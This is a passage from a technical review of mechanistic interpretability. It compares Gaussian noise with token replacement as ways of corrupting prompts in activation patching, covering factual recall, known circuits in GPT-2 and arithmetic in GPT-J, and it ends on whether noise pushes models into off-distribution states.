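The shares in the last column are calculated from the ratios. With noise and probability, the combination that Meng and colleagues used, the last token has a moderate lead over the middle tokens. Keeping the noise but switching to the logit difference puts the middle tokens ahead.

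Token replacement produces a weaker peak in the middle layers than noise does, but on both metrics it gives the last subject token a larger lead. It therefore weakens the evidence for the claim about the layer and strengthens the evidence for the claim about the token, so the flatter peak alone does not justify rejecting the whole early site.

The ratio depends more on the metric than on the corruption method. Switching from logit difference to probability multiplies the ratio by 3.5 under replacement and by 2.3 under noise. Switching from noise to replacement multiplies it by 2.5 with probability and by 1.6 with logit difference. Zhang and Nanda found that probability favours the last token at other window sizes too.

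A likely reason is that probability depends exponentially on the logits, so it gives disproportionate weight to large recoveries. If restoring the last token tends to have a few large effects and restoring the middle tokens has many small ones, measuring by probability will widen the difference between them. Replacement starts closer to zero than noise does, which would explain why the choice of metric matters more for replacement. This explanation fits the four ratios, but the paper doesn't test it.

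The ratios are also an imprecise test of the original claim because they sum over all layers, including the first few, where the general influence of the first MLP dominates. The middle tokens might score highly on the logit difference because restoring the first MLP at "iff" or "el" helps the model recognize "Eiffel", not because the model has retrieved a fact there. A ratio restricted to layers around 16 would be more informative. Summing also lets negative effects cancel positive ones.

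Even so, a lead of 1.22 to 1 is too small to single out one token as the place where recall happens. It fits better with a model that starts processing the subject as soon as it has enough of the name, as Meng and colleagues' own trace of "Mitsubishi Electric" also suggested. The last subject token has an advantage because the most complete version of the name is available there, but MLPs at earlier tokens also contribute to the answer.

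### One layer at a time

The noise peak is clear only when several layers are restored together. When Zhang and Nanda restored single MLP layers at the last subject token, they found a weak peak or none in the middle of the network, whichever corruption method and metric they used. The clearest peak, at layer 15 with noise and probability, was fairly weak. The two methods' results therefore differ much less for single layers than for groups of layers.

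The researchers then asked how much of a window's effect comes from adding up the small effects of its members. Let $e(k)$ be the effect of restoring layer $k$ alone and $E_5(l)$ the effect of restoring the five layers around layer $l$ together. The comparison value for layer 4, for example, is

$$S_5(4) = e(2) + e(3) + e(4) + e(5) + e(6)$$

They divided the highest joint effect in the middle layers by the highest sum. If the effects of single layers simply added up, the result would be 1. For noise and probability, the original setting, it was higher at all three window sizes:

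| Layers in the window | Joint peak divided by summed peak | Summed peak as a share of the joint peak |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 | 71% |
| 5 | 1.75 | 57% |
| 10 | 1.59 | 63% |

For the other combinations of window size, metric and corruption, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the sum. Zhang and Nanda conclude that sliding windows tend to amplify weak localization from single layers.

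As the last column shows, small effects from neighbouring layers add up to more than half of each joint peak, which is expected when more of the computation is restored. The remaining 29% to 43% needs a further explanation, such as layers that perform a step together.

Some of that remainder may come from the metric. In an invented example, the corrupted run gives "Paris" a probability of 5%, and restoring any one of five layers raises its logit by 0.3, independently of the others. Restoring one layer raises the probability by 1.63 points, so the five separate gains add up to 8.2 points. Restoring all five together raises the logit by 1.5 and the probability by 14.1 points, which is 1.7 times that sum even though the layers don't interact. The ratio of 1.75 for five-layer windows could therefore arise largely from the way softmax turns logits into probabilities. The researchers also found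 an excess with the logit difference, which is better evidence of interaction because adding logits doesn't inflate that metric in the same way.

The single-layer results are evidence against the idea that one MLP layer holds a given fact and supplies it alone. They are consistent with many layers each supplying a little, as Meng and colleagues proposed when they described outputs accumulating over several layers.

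An experiment in the opposite direction, from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), agrees with this. It used 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly, drawn from eight relations. The researchers ran a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and, at the last subject token, replaced an MLP layer's entire hidden vector with the one from the Colosseum prompt. This vector completely determines the MLP's output, but replacing it had a negligible effect on the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome".

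Restoring one clean MLP layer therefore does little to recover an answer, and inserting one layer from another subject does little to remove it. If the layers were redundant (an OR gate), that would explain the weak effect of insertion but not of restoration. If every layer were necessary (an AND gate), the reverse would be true. Small contributions spread over many layers would explain both results. So would a model in which these MLPs matter little and most of the information bypasses them through the residual stream. We can't distinguish these last two possibilities from these two experiments.

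### GPT-2 large and GPT-J

Zhang and Nanda repeated parts of the comparison on two other models. GPT-2 large, about half the size of GPT-2 XL, gives the correct answers in PairedFacts an average probability of 41.1%, with an average logit difference of 5.88. Using windows of three and five layers, Zhang and Nanda again found that noise concentrated the effects in early-middle MLP layers more strongly than token replacement did.

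GPT-J is the most confident of the three, at 50.1% and 7.36. The researchers restored five-layer windows at every token in this model and confirmed that, under both corruptions, probability emphasizes the last subject token more than the logit difference does. They don't report by what factor, if any, the peak under noise exceeded the peak under token replacement in GPT-J.

The evidence for the gap between noise and replacement in the middle layers comes from two sizes of GPT-2. OpenAI trained both on the same kind of data with the same basic design, so the second model is a weak test of whether the gap occurs in other models. GPT-J would have been a better test because a different group trained it and its attention and MLP run in parallel within each layer.

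### What Zhang and Nanda recommend

The researchers don't call the noise results illusory or overly inflated. One reason is that replacement produces the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks. Later in the paper, they warn that noise could conceivably lead to unreliable or illusory results because it gives the model inputs unlike any in its training data. The two statements are compatible because the factual experiments show that the maps differ, but not which one is wrong.

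Some later citations make stronger claims than the original paper. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024), which adapts patching to models that process both images and text, cites the paper for the claim that noise "can produce illusory results". It uses token replacement for its text prompts.

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement whenever possible, but accept noise when the experimenter can't find a comparable subject or match the number of tokens. This exception covers many facts, because a long or unusual name may have no counterpart with the same number of tokens and a known, different answer. A dataset that excludes such names may represent the model's knowledge poorly. PairedFacts has only 290 prompts, while Meng and colleagues could average results across 1,000.

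They also recommend the logit difference over probability, partly because it filters out components that promote a whole class of answers. Suppose an attention head raises the logits of all cities equally. Restoring it makes "Paris" more probable, but the logits of "Paris" and "Kyoto" rise by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. Excluding such a head is useful to an experimenter who wants to know where the model retrieves this tower's city, but the logit difference is too narrow for finding everything that helps the model answer.

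A further recommendation is to vary which tokens are corrupted when a prompt contains several that matter, since different corruptions trace different information. The factual experiments in the paper corrupt only the subject, so their maps show where information about the subject matters but reveal little about where the model determines that the question is about a city rather than, for instance, a height.

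The experiments have other limits. The dataset is small and hand-picked, and the largest model has 6 billion weights. The researchers restored clean activations in corrupted runs but left the reverse, inserting corrupted activations into clean runs, for later work. In the factual experiments they restored only MLP outputs, so they did not test whether token replacement reproduces the strongest effect that Meng and colleagues found, where restoring a single hidden state at layer 15 recovered almost half the lost probability.

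They also compared replacement with noise at only one level, three standard deviations. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the success of noise corruption is very sensitive to this level, and that the model can still give the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker than the original. Meng and colleagues' draft reported both sites with noise of about 2.2 standard deviations, so the threshold may vary between prompts. The factor of two to five might change at other noise levels.

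### Replacement in Mamba and Pythia

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) is the closest later test of the early site with replaced subjects. It compares Mamba-2.8b, a recurrent language model with neither attention layers nor separate MLPs, with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. Sharma and Bau had both worked on MEMIT, which used noise to trace facts, but here they followed the advice to swap subjects, to avoid states that ordinary text wouldn't produce.

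They sampled 400 facts from six relations, including the capitals of countries, the headquarters of companies and the sports that athletes play. For each fact, they randomly chose another subject from the same relation whose answer was different. For instance, Pelé replaced Michael Jordan in "Michael Jordan professionally played", which changed the expected answer from basketball to soccer. They measured effects in probability and divided each one by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

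In Mamba, restoring the hidden state at the last subject token had a strong effect through the early and middle layers. Restoring the hidden state at the last prompt token had almost no effect until about layer 46, after which it recovered the clean answer completely. Both sites therefore showed an effect without added noise. However, restoring a hidden state shows where information about the player is, not where the model retrieves the sport.

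The results for Pythia are more directly relevant to the disputed peak. When Sharma and colleagues restored windows of ten MLP layers, almost a third of Pythia's 32, they saw an effect at the early site and not at the late one, much as Meng and colleagues had described for GPT-2 XL. They saw barely any pattern when they restored one layer at a time.

Token replacement can therefore produce an early MLP site in a transformer, so the site is not purely a product of noise. The experiment can't show whether noise would have made the site several times larger, because the researchers didn't run noise on the same facts. The Pythia result and the flat replacement curves in GPT-2 XL are compatible if the middle MLPs have a real but modest joint effect that noise enlarges. The results could also differ because the models or facts differ. Six relations with randomly drawn subjects are a narrower sample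 than CounterFact, and a site that is consistent across six relations might become less distinct when averaged over more relations.

### Newer models

No published experiment appears to compare noise with replaced subjects on factual recall in newer models. In the closest work, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) tests factual recall but compares noise with a fitted constant, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) compares noise with neutral words but studies phrases that make a model change language.

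Researchers have extended the noise experiments to newer models but have not added a token replacement condition. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, using 100 correctly predicted facts. In the GPT and LLaMA models, they found the largest effects in early MLP layers at the last subject token. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers had larger effects than the MLPs.

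A follow-up experiment by Choe and colleagues made the second result harder to interpret. Severing early attention layers in the Qwen and DeepSeek models hardly reduced the effect of a restored state, whereas severing early MLPs in GPT and LLaMA reduced it substantially. They attribute the mismatch to the severing method, which they think doesn't suppress attention enough. When they instead set the outputs of attention layers to zero, the models became worse at producing words associated with the subject. They don't test another possible explanation, that noise exaggerates the role of early attention because these layers receive the noisy embeddings almost directly.

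*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also uses noise but reports a different order for Qwen, with the main early site in the MLPs and early attention secondary. The two studies use different facts and normalize the effects differently, so the disagreement may be unrelated to the corruption. Running Qwen with swapped subjects instead of noise would at least show whether the early attention effect depends on noise.

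*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* uses the recommended metric, logit difference, but corrupts the prompt with noise rather than the recommended token replacement. It takes the wrong answer from CounterFact, which supplies a false object for every fact. For a road in Virginia, the false object is Milan. Using the supplied object removes the need for a paired prompt, but the choice of wrong answer affects what the metric can filter out. Virginia and Milan are different kinds of place, so a component that favours American states over Italian cities would raise the logit difference even if it carried no information about that particular road.

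## Checks on tasks whose circuit was already studied

Noise and token replacement give different maps of where factual recall happens in a model. Comparing the maps isn't enough to tell which is more accurate, because nobody knows independently where GPT-2 XL recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. For a few simpler tasks, earlier researchers had already identified the attention heads involved. Zhang and Nanda ran both corruptions on three of these tasks and compared the heads each one detected with the published findings. They also tested arithmetic, where earlier researchers had singled out certain MLP layers.

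A circuit is the set of components that carries out a task, together with the connections between them. The researchers who mapped the published circuits relied heavily on patching, and they corrupted their prompts by replacing tokens rather than adding noise. Their circuits may therefore omit heads that only noise would reveal, which would favour token replacement in any comparison that uses these circuits as the reference. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) calls such hand-found circuits an "imperfect reference standard", which researchers use for lack of a ground truth.

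### A task with two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). John, the subject, appears twice, and the researchers call the two mentions S1 and S2. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Over 100,000 sentences, it scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time.

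According to Wang and colleagues, the model detects which name is repeated and outputs the other one. They assign 26 of the 144 heads to this circuit. The main types are:

- Duplicate-token heads operate at S2. They attend to S1, meaning that they give it a large weight when they gather information from earlier tokens, and they pass on a signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads supply a similar signal by a longer route.
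- S-inhibition heads operate at the last token. They pick up this signal and reduce the attention that the name movers pay to John.
- Name movers also operate at the last token. They copy the name they attend to, here "Mary", into the prediction.
- Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, which works against the right answer.

The researchers found most of these heads with path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a version of the sentence that had three unrelated names in place of Mary and both mentions of John. They let this change reach only chosen later components, such as the final logits, and held the other heads at their original values.

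Some of the evidence in "Interpretability in the Wild" needed no corrupted prompt. To check that name movers copy names, the paper passed the model's vector for a name through a head's weights and looked at the five tokens with the highest scores. The name was among them more than 95% of the time for the three name movers and less than 20% of the time for an average head. The evidence for the name movers therefore depends less on token replacement than the evidence for the full list of heads in the circuit.

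The 26 heads reproduce 87% of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56, but the list is incomplete. When the researchers searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, they found groups that left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart. When they disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The list includes eight of these backup heads.

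### Detections with S2 corrupted

Zhang and Nanda corrupted only S2. For token replacement, they replaced S2 with the indirect object's name, so the example became "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer changed to "John". For noise, they kept the words the same and added noise to the embedding of S2. They then restored the output of one head at a time, at all token positions, and averaged the effect over 500 sentences. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect.

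The table lists which of the 13 heads in the five types above were detected. Each head is labeled by its layer number and head number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Metric and corruption | Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | S-inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | Duplicate-token (0.1, 3.0) | Induction (5.5, 6.9) | Negative name movers (10.7, 11.10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
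| Logit difference, replacement | 9.9 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | none | 5.5 | both | 7 |
| Logit difference, noise | 9.9 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 3.0 | 5.5 | both | 8 |
| Probability, replacement | 9.9 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | none | 5.5 | 10.7 | 6 |
| Probability, noise | none | 7.9, 8.6 | 3.0 | 5.5 | both | 6 |
| KL divergence, replacement | 9.9 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | none | 5.5 | both | 7 |
| KL divergence, noise | none | 7.9, 8.6 | none | 5.5 | both | 5 |

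Zhang and Nanda stress that the two corruptions detect different heads under every metric, but the size of the difference depends on the metric. With the logit difference, which they recommend, noise detects every head that replacement detects, plus one duplicate-token head. Replacement has a clear advantage only with the KL divergence. A head whose effect falls just short of the two-standard-deviation cutoff counts as missed, so a difference of one head could come from a small difference in effect.

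Neither corruption detected any head outside the published circuit. The one anomaly was head 0.10, which appeared harmful with noise under probability and KL divergence, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

When probability was the metric, token replacement missed the negative name mover 11.10. Swapping S2 had left the indirect object ("Mary") with an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, short of the −0.027 cutoff for detecting a harmful head. Noise was milder and left the indirect object with a probability of 0.13, so both negative name movers showed up.

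Every combination missed heads 9.6 and 10.0, two of the three name movers that write the answer directly. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the whole circuit required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

### Later years

The next task uses sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced this ability in GPT-2 small to seven attention heads and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11. They concluded that the heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs raise the probability of later years.

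Hanna et al. (2023) studied how GPT-2 small predicts the end year of an event from its start year. They found the circuit by path patching from prompts in which "01" replaced the last two digits of the start year. To test it, they fed the original prompt only through the circuit and the "01" prompt through the rest of the model. The model kept 89.5% of its original performance, measured as the total probability of years after the start year minus that of the other years.

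Zhang and Nanda used the same "01" replacement. They also tried noise on the two digits, restored each head in turn and averaged over 300 prompts. The heads with a positive effect were:

| Metric | Corruption | Among the seven published heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Replacement | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Logit difference | Noise | 7.10, 9.1 | 0.9, 8.10, 10.4 |
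| Probability | Replacement | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | none |
| Probability | Noise | 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 9.1 | 6.1, 7.11 |
| KL divergence | Replacement | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | none |
| KL divergence | Noise | 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 9.1 | 6.1, 7.11 |

Zhang and Nanda describe the noise results as "extremely noisy" and inconsistent with the earlier findings. Their plots support the "extremely noisy" description, because the effects under noise are spread over many heads, while token replacement gives a few clear ones. Using noise with the logit difference as the metric, they found only two of the published heads, along with three others that seemed to help and three that seemed to harm.

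The verdict on noise is too harsh for the other two metrics, probability and KL divergence. Noise found five of the seven published heads under both, while replacement found three under probability and four under KL divergence. Noise also included two heads that weren't on the published list, but one of them, 6.1, appears in the greater-than list in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, so it may not be a mistake.

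Head 6.1 also changes sign between metrics. With noise, it appears helpful under probability and KL divergence but harmful under the logit difference. This may be partly because the logit difference in this task is the sum of the logits of all years after the start year minus the sum for all earlier years. For a start year of 1720, there are 79 later endings and 20 earlier ones, so a head that raised the logits of all two-digit endings equally would raise the metric. For a start year of 1780, the same head would lower the metric. In the task with names, which has only two candidate answers, an equal increase cancels out.

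Using the published circuit as the reference favours replacement more in the greater-than task than in indirect object identification. In indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues found the circuit by replacing all three names, while Zhang and Nanda replaced only S2. For greater-than, Zhang and Nanda used the same replacement that Hanna and colleagues had used to find the circuit, so some agreement with it is unsurprising. That replacement, a start year ending in 01, is also less typical of its task than a swapped name, because the clean prompts in Hanna and colleagues' dataset use start years ending in 02 to 98.

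### Function arguments

Programmers often describe a Python function in a docstring, a short text that lists the function's arguments in order. A small transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs can predict the next argument in such a list. In Zhang and Nanda's version, the prompt defines a function with several arguments, describes two of them, and stops where the third should appear. The model gets the answer right 56% of the time.

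Earlier work had found that heads 3.0 and 3.6 copy the argument's name to the end of the prompt. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the name where it occurs in the function's definition, either with noise or by substituting a random word, as the original study of the circuit had done. They then restored every head at each position separately, using 200 prompts. At the last position, they found the following helpful heads:

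| Metric | Replacement | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2.3, 3.0, 3.5, 3.6 | 1.4, 1.5, 2.2, 2.3, 3.0, 3.6, 3.7 |
| Probability | 3.0, 3.6 | 3.0, 3.6 |
| KL divergence | 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 | 2.2, 2.3, 3.0, 3.5, 3.6 |

Heads 3.0 and 3.6 appear in every cell and typically had the largest effects. Under probability, noise and replacement give the same list. Under the logit difference, noise gives 14 combinations of head and position and replacement gives 7, counting the detections at other positions and the harmful heads.

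The strongest effects lead to the same conclusion with either noise or replacement. The results differ for weaker effects, but the comparison doesn't show how many of the extra heads found with noise are false detections, because the circuit was originally found with replacement, which may have missed some heads that contribute a little.

### Arithmetic in GPT-J

Noise gave the higher peak in factual recall, which might suggest that it exaggerates peaks in general. Arithmetic is a counterexample.

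Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, asked GPT-J simple arithmetic questions and replaced the numbers in them to see which components affected the answer. At the last token, the largest MLP effects were in layers 19 and 20. When they chose replacement numbers that left the result unchanged, such as 14 + 18 in place of 25 + 7, the effect of these MLPs dropped sharply. This suggests that the MLPs contribute information about the result and not just about the numbers in the question. Gaussian noise doesn't allow this control because it can't replace the numbers with others that have the same sum.

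Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J two solved examples followed by an addition, subtraction or multiplication problem. They corrupted both numbers in the final problem and restored one MLP layer at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, token replacement produced a peak up to four times as sharp as Gaussian noise did, on both logit difference and probability. For multiplication, the two corruptions gave nearly the same result.

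Noise therefore doesn't generally produce higher peaks than token replacement. But the arithmetic and factual experiments differ in more than the task. In the arithmetic experiment, Zhang and Nanda restored single layers at the equals sign that ends the prompt, which they had not corrupted, whereas in the factual experiment they restored groups of layers at a corrupted token. The reversal might come from the token's position, the number of layers restored, or arithmetic itself, and the experiments don't separate these effects.

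Stolfo and colleagues' own metric makes the peak under replacement look far more dramatic. With $r$ for the right answer and $r'$ for the answer to the corrupted problem, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P_{\text{pt}}(r) - P_{*}(r)}{P_{*}(r)} + \frac{P_{*}(r') - P_{\text{pt}}(r')}{P_{\text{pt}}(r')}\right]$$

The first term divides the gain in the right answer's probability by that probability in the corrupted run. Suppose restoring a layer raises the probability by 0.9 percentage points. The first term would be 9 if replacement had lowered the probability to 0.1%, but 0.18 if noise had lowered it only to 5%. Zhang and Nanda found that this term usually dominates under replacement, where the probability in the corrupted run tends to be tiny. A tall peak on this metric may therefore mostly reflect how far the corruption lowered the answer's probability.

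### Corrupting S1 and IO instead

Zhang and Nanda missed at least two of the three name movers with both methods when they corrupted S2. They then corrupted S1 and IO instead, leaving S2 unchanged. Token replacement might turn the example into "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to". For the noise method, they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the same two tokens.

Five of the six combinations of corruption and metric now detected all three name movers. The sixth, token replacement with probability as the metric, detected only one of them, head 9.9. With logit difference as the metric, Gaussian noise and token replacement detected the same heads, including both negative name movers. No combination detected any S-inhibition head.

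The mechanism that Wang and colleagues described can explain the change. When "Mary" replaces S2, both names are still in the prompt, but the model predicts the wrong one. Restoring an S-inhibition head helps redirect the attention of all the name movers to the correct name, while restoring one name mover corrects only that head's contribution. When Alice and Bob replace the original pair, redirecting attention can't recover "Mary", because her name is no longer in the prompt. Restoring a name mover still helps, because its clean output carries the name.

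In this task, the choice of token affected the list of heads more than the kind of corruption did. With the logit difference as the metric, switching from replacement to noise changed the list by one head when S2 was corrupted and did not change it when S1 and IO were corrupted. Replacing S1 and IO instead of S2 removed four heads from the list and added two.

Replacing a different token doesn't always move every effect. Stolfo and colleagues also kept the numbers and replaced the operator, turning a sum into a product. The early effects moved to the operator's tokens, but the attention and MLP effects at the last token stayed in the same places. Components near the output may respond to any change in the answer, whichever part of the question caused it.

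Researchers still corrupt prompts in different ways for the task with names. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses three unrelated names, as Wang and colleagues did. In Zhang and Nanda's test, this removed so much information that the original indirect object kept a probability of only 0.0005. Probability then detected neither negative name mover, while the logit difference still could. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) replaces only S2, using a third name instead of the indirect object's. The resulting prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", favours neither original name, whereas Zhang and Nanda's replacement makes "John" the right answer. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, can generate corrupted prompts automatically by swapping entities or single words. Heimersheim and Nanda advise trying a range of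 corrupted prompts.

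## Whether noise pushes the model into states it never normally enters

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise and token replacement give different maps of recall partly because noise takes the model off-distribution. The noised input is certainly off-distribution, because during training GPT-2 XL only received embeddings from a fixed list of about 50,000, each with a position vector added, and a noised embedding matches none of them. But the model may still process an unfamiliar input normally, so the important question for a map of recall is whether the layers above the noise work as they do on ordinary text.

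### How far noise moves an embedding

Let $e$ be the embedding of a subject token, with $d$ components that have mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The noise $n$ has independent components with mean zero and standard deviation $3s$. In a vector this long, random fluctuations mostly average out, so the squared lengths are

$$\|e\|^2 \approx ds^2 \qquad\qquad \|e+n\|^2 \approx ds^2 + 9ds^2 = 10ds^2$$

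The noised embedding is therefore $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as long as the original. Its direction changes too. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and here it is

$$\cos(e, e+n) = \frac{e \cdot (e+n)}{\|e\|\,\|e+n\|} \approx \frac{ds^2}{\sqrt{10}\,ds^2} \approx 0.32$$

This cosine corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees. Because GPT-2 XL's embeddings have 1,600 components, the cosine stays within about 0.02 of this value for most draws. Most draws therefore turn the embedding by nearly the same angle, but each towards a different random direction.

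GPT-2 applies layer normalization to the noised vector before any attention or MLP block uses it. This subtracts the mean of the vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Dividing every component by the same number shortens an overlong vector but doesn't restore its original direction. The first attention block therefore receives a vector of ordinary length that points mostly in the direction of the noise.

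The table compares this with two other ways of corrupting an embedding. The last column gives the distance between the clean and corrupted vectors after scaling both to length 1. The scaled vectors approximate the first layer's input.

| Corruption | Length relative to the original | Cosine with the original | Distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding noise of $3s$ | 3.2 | 0.32 | 1.17 |
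| Replacing the embedding with noise of $s$ | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Swapping in an unrelated real token | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* uses the corruption in the second row. After scaling, the noise used in causal tracing leaves the embedding closer to the original than a swap for an unrelated token does. The noise is still unusual because it moves the embedding to a region with no tokens, whereas a swapped token has an embedding the model was trained on. Even the weaker noise that matches the covariance of real embeddings, if added to the subject, would give a cosine of only about 0.71 with the original embedding.

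Layer normalization changes the copy that each block reads, but not the residual stream itself. At a subject position with position vector $p$, the stream after layer $l$ is

$$h^{(l)} = e + n + p + \sum_{k \le l}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right)$$

The noise stays in this sum at full size unless a later layer's output cancels it. Its share of the sum shrinks as the layers add their outputs, at a rate that depends on how large those outputs are. The term $n$ appears only at the subject's positions. The embeddings of "is in" are clean, so the noise affects those positions only through attention.

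The type of activation restored therefore matters more with noise than with token replacement. Restoring the whole hidden state at the last subject token removes the noise $n$ from that position in all later layers, but restoring only MLP outputs leaves $n$ in place, so the next layers receive clean MLP outputs mixed with noise. Zhang and Nanda restored only MLP outputs when they compared the two methods on factual recall.

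These figures are for a subject embedding of typical size that is independent of the noise, and the cosine ignores the position vector. With noise added, an embedding half as long as usual would grow to about six times its original length, with a cosine of 0.16. The distance of 1.41 for a swap is calculated with a cosine of zero between unrelated tokens. Real embeddings can share directions, especially those of similar names, so a swap may move the vector less than that.

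### Attention in the task with two names

The geometry shows that the input is abnormal, but it doesn't show whether the model's components stop working. The most direct evidence comes from GPT-2 small completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and examined the name movers, the attention heads that copy the name they attend to into the prediction.

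On 500 clean prompts, the name mover heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Token replacement reversed the names' roles but preserved this pattern, because the corrupted prompt was another ordinary example of the task. Under noise, the heads gave 0.26 of their attention to the right name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that noise disrupts the heads as well as removing information.

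But properly working heads should also divide their attention almost evenly here, because with the second "John" unreadable, nothing in the sentence indicates whether Mary or John is giving the drink. The total attention to the two names is slightly more informative. It was 0.47 under noise, less than the right name alone received in the clean runs, so at least 0.11 of the attention moved to other tokens. Uncertainty between the names doesn't obviously explain that shift.

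Stronger evidence comes from the next experiment, in which Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the wrong name. This brought the normalized logit difference to 1.04, a full recovery, after token replacement, but only to 0.49 after noise. The name movers' attention also returned nearly to normal after replacement, but not after noise.

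If noise had only hidden the repeated name, restoring the heads that pass on this information should have repaired the damage, as it did after replacement. The repair fell short, which suggests that noise also affects the name movers by another route. Zhang and Nanda speculate that other corrupted information flows into the name movers.

Replacing the second "John" with a third name would be a useful control, because it removes the repetition but keeps every word ordinary. If restoring the S-inhibition heads brought performance back fully on this prompt, the shortfall under noise would be hard to attribute to the missing repetition. If it recovered only half, losing the repetition could be enough to explain the result. Zhang and Nanda don't report this test.

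Their other piece of evidence is head 0.10, which appeared harmful only under noise. On clean prompts, it attends from the second "John" to the first and signals that the name is repeated. Under noise, most of this attention disappears.

The lost attention explains why the head's output is wrong in the corrupted run, but not why restoring the correct output does harm. Because the patch overwrites the faulty output, the harm must come from how later layers respond to a correct signal while the rest of the run is noisy. Off-distribution states might cause this kind of anomaly, although a single head with a small effect is weak evidence that they do.

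Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative. It comes from one task in a 12-layer model, where they added noise to one token, whereas the factual recall experiments added noise to a whole name in a 48-layer model.

Noise also had opposite effects in the two tasks, which makes it harder to explain the maps of factual recall with this evidence. In the task with names, restoration worked about half as well under noise as under replacement. In factual recall, restoring the middle MLPs worked two to five times better under noise. If noise prevented later components from using a restored signal, it should lower the factual peak, not raise it. Off-distribution states could still raise the peak in some other way, but the task with names gives no example of this.

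### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unnatural state doesn't necessarily mislead the experimenter. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls an activation divergent if it lies outside the set that natural inputs of the relevant class produce, and it distinguishes harmless from pernicious divergence.

Divergence is harmless to many claims if the rest of the computation ignores it. Let $\psi$ be that computation and $X$ a set of natural activations. The behavioural null space contains every change $v$ that never affects the result:

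$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}$$

For example, if the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$ and $Wv = 0$, then $W(x+v) = Wx$, so adding $v$ does not change that step's output.

Noise on the subject can't lie entirely in the null space, since the experimenter adds it to change the answer. But the answer could change because the later layers can no longer read the name, or because the noise sets off computations that ordinary prompts don't.

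Grant and colleagues call the second possibility a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but becomes active after an intervention and affects the output. Such a pathway makes divergence pernicious when the experimenter wants to learn how the model normally works. They demonstrate this with a small network that receives four numbers and has three hidden units:

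$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\; x_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The network adds up the three units and outputs class A if the total is positive. Each class has two natural inputs. The experimenter subtracts the average B input from the average A input, which gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adds this difference to each B input.

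| Input | $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

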